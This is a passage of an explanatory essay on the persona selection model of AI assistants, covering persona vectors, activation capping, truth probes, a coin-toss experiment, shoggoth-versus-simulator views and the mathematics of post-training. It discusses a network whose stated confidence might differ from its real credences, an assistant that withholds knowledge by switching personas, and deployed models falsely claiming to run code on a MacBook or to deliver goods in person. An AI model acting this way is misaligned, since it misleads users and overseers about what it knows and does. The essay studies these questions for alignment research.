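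Other researchers have found similar continuity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for personality traits early in OLMo's pretraining that still steered the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotional content in pretrained models as well as in post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence may be biased, since researchers may find representations from pretraining easier to interpret and so overlook the ones that post-training added.

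Continuity of traits also doesn't show that the Assistant's factual beliefs come from any human character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could leave it a patchwork, for example with a consultant's manner and a combination of opinions on different subjects that no single person would hold.

Lu and colleagues also measured how firmly models stay near the Assistant end in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models acting as users. Helping with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, but conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved them far away. The latest user message predicted a model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change in position since its previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that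 post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

This bears on the reversed truth signals that Lampinen and colleagues found, since one of their conversations was about whether the model was conscious. The Assistant may not have changed its mind about its own experiences. The weight may have moved to a different speaker who had always held the other view. Lu and colleagues offer a way to test this. Their method, activation capping, prevents a network's activations h from falling below a threshold τ along the axis v:

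$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If v has length 1 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3 when the activations measure 2 along the axis and changes nothing when they measure 7. Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. A researcher could cap a model during the chakras conversation and check whether the truth probe still reversed. If it no longer did, a change of speaker would be the better explanation for the original reversal.

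### A character's mistake and an author's mistake

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the persona selection model allows more than one explanation. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know the right figure and want the character to be wrong, or may want the character to be right but not know the figure. The number may also have some purpose unrelated to the character, such as a coded message to readers. Only this last case would count against their account, because in the first two the author is still doing their best to write the character.

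Suppose an assistant gives the wrong year for a treaty. If the network is portraying a mistaken character, the right year should appear when the model plays a careful historian, and a probe might find it even while the Assistant is wrong. The false belief then belongs to the Assistant, just as belief in the aether belongs to the simulated Darwin. The model that claimed there were 38 states is probably an example of this case. If the network lacks the information, every persona should get the year wrong or guess, and no probe should recover it.

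A network can be unsure of an answer while the character it simulates sounds confident. Marks and colleagues think that assistants miscount the letter R in "strawberry" because the network doesn't know the number. But the network is predicting the words of a helpful expert, who would know. It might give "two" a probability of 0.5 and "three" 0.4, yet each sampled reply would state a number confidently, and the uncertainty would show only across many replies. A novelist who plays chess badly would also struggle to write a grandmaster's moves, and readers wouldn't conclude from a blunder on the page that the grandmaster thinks it is a good move. The wrong count is therefore poor evidence about what the Assistant believes, even if one thinks the Assistant has beliefs.

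Contradictory answers are harder to attribute to either the network's ignorance or the Assistant's beliefs. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in the reasoning it wrote before replying. Its reply then began with "No", called the equation incorrect, and reversed itself with an apology. The network evidently had the arithmetic right, and the Assistant dropped the denial too quickly for it to count as a belief. Marks and colleagues point to the model's strong tendency to answer "No" to simple questions like this. Their best guess is that the network combines two incompatible descriptions of the Assistant, as knowledgeable and as someone who says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare this to an actor following inconsistent stage directions.

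That explanation is possible but hard to test. On the mixture account, "No" should have raised the weight of authors who reject the sum, and the assistant should have defended that answer in the rest of its reply. Marks and colleagues note that assistants do often go to great lengths to stay consistent with their own opening words. The assistant may have reversed its answer because almost no real author denies that 3 + 5 = 8, but the account doesn't predict when an assistant will defend an opening and when it will abandon it.

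### A fair coin after post-training

Marks and colleagues also report a result that a pure mixture over authors doesn't predict. They wrote the start of a user's message that offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user reports the result, and the model continues the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 0.88 and "tails" 0.01.

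The pattern held across 50 versions, including ones that swapped the sides of the coin, so it wasn't a preference for the word "heads". The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each outcome about half the probability, which is reasonable both as a prediction of what a user would report and as a credence about a coin. The post-trained model's probabilities are reasonable in neither sense, and they favor the outcome the Assistant would prefer, although the Assistant isn't the one speaking.

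*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) explains why it is surprising that the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks affects predictions of the user's words. Standard post-training adjusts the network only for its predictions of the Assistant's words, so it gives no direct signal about what users write. When the study fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful replies to ordinary requests, the preference shrank or reversed, even though the users in the training data were benign. In all six comparisons on post-trained models, a separate measurement of the Assistant's own choices between tasks also predicted which pairs of tasks would most distort the model's predictions of the user's coin flip.

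Training the Assistant evidently changes how the network predicts other people, though outside chats post-trained models usually still produce text like that of pretrained ones. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it continued with computer code, as if the request were part of a file. But if the Assistant's preferences can affect a simulated user's report of a coin toss, its opinions might also affect what a simulated historian reports. A researcher comparing a post-trained model's answers across personas can't assume that those personas are independent of the Assistant.

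### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of positions. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, much like the simulator Janus described, and only the Assistant inside the simulation pursues goals. At the other extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Writers on AI call this agent a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction.

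If the network only runs a simulation, it uses its internal estimates to predict characters, and beliefs belong to the Assistant. If the network has goals, it may also have credences that it uses to pursue them, and the Assistant's stated confidence could differ from those credences whenever that helped the network achieve its goals.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks a persona for each situation. Suppose a pretrained network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob's "I don't know" would be honest, but the system would still be withholding information, so the Assistant's beliefs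 would be a misleading guide to what the system knows. A reader suggested testing whether a probe trained on the Assistant's lies would also detect the switch to Bob.

The argument for the operating-system view is that there is little need for post-training to create a new agent. Pretraining has already taught the network to imitate many people who pursue goals, and a helpful person could show the behaviour that post-training conversations call for. Adapting an existing character is probably easier than learning new goals from scratch. The argument against it is that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go through self-play. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They also cite evidence that a small share of a network's internal features, under 1 per cent in one study, appears only after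 post-training. Those features could still matter if they controlled the choice of persona.

### Playing a role and realising it

Chalmers claims that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", as quoted in the forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*. An actor who plays a doctor behaves like one only within the play, whereas someone who realises the role is a doctor. If the Assistant is like the real doctor, its quasi-beliefs belong to the system that the user is talking to, not to some other speaker playing the Assistant.

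Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection essay, asked what the same model is doing when it writes replies as John F. Kennedy, such as "I was born in 1917". It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy. If the Assistant is different, Lindsey argued, the reason may be that post-training treats it differently, which experiments could test. Or it may be that the Assistant has never existed outside the model, so there is no original that the model could portray wrongly.

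*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives another reason. A character who believes he is Kennedy will find that he can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and that he can write in every common programming language. A character who believes it is an AI assistant will find users, files and a program that runs its code, as expected. The evidence therefore favours the Assistant as an accurate description of the system, and the post predicts that it would be fairly hard to train a model on many coding tasks and still have it describe itself as a 1960s president. This argument is persuasive for beliefs about what the speaker is, but it doesn't apply to most other beliefs, since an honest AI assistant and a dishonest one would find the same users and files, and either could be wrong about a treaty.

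*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks for the difference that Lindsey asked about. It argues that a network could start to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions, which affect what it processes next, instead of as predictions about somebody else. It reports that post-trained models recognise and react to their own text, and interprets this as a shift in that direction. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that pretrained models can't recognise when they are generating text, while a post-trained model can tell its own writing from that of people and other models after a sentence or two. It concludes that, to the extent a model has a self, that self is the Assistant.

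These results weaken the view that the Assistant is one character among equals, but they are less informative about credence. Post-trained models assign far higher probability to their own replies than to people's, so a model could use this difference to identify its own text. It could also recognise a sentence as its own without believing it.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) makes the more basic objection that philosophers must eventually decide whether a system has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. But a quasi-belief that predicts what the assistant will do and tends to be true may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

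### Why heavier post-training matters

Experiments on pretrained models can show which characters a network can imitate, but not which of them remains after post-training, how firmly it stays in place, or what happens when the model's words have consequences. Deployed assistants provide some evidence on these questions. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Developers are unlikely to have trained their models to make either claim, and a person in the same position might write either one, so the influence of human authors evidently survived post-training.

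Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify its cause, however. One of the essay's authors noted in the discussion that power-seeking could come equally well from a character or from an agent behind it. Telling the two apart requires comparisons like the coin test, which only Anthropic can run on Claude.

The mixture reading also has less support as post-training gets heavier. If r is the reward for a reply y and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the distribution that does best on both is

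$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, and raters give "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With β at 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.82, which still depends a good deal on what the authors wrote. With β at 0.2, it rises to 0.996, and the raters' preference almost entirely determines the answer.

Reward can also come from tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs. These tests give a model some of the contact with the world that Hofweber and colleagues found missing in pretraining, and could make the Assistant's beliefs about code more accurate.

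Post-training can also teach things that no author in the training text knew. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special format Claude uses to request a tool. They explain this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the format. A commenter doubted that this is only a shift of weight among existing characters. If no existing character had the skill, a character with it started at zero weight, and Bayes' rule can't raise a weight from zero. Studies disagree on how much post-training adds. In one, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

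Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the account hadn't seemed to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This was an impression they hadn't measured, and newer models have since replaced the ones it was based on. They think the account could plausibly stay useful or become much less useful.

One commenter expects the Assistant to persist but to become less and less like anyone in the training text, until the distinction between the character and the network no longer holds. It would then make little sense to ask whether a stated confidence of 70 per cent belonged to the Assistant or to the network. Researchers also could not trace the figure to how any group of people writes, so they would have to judge it by how often claims made with that confidence turned out to be true.
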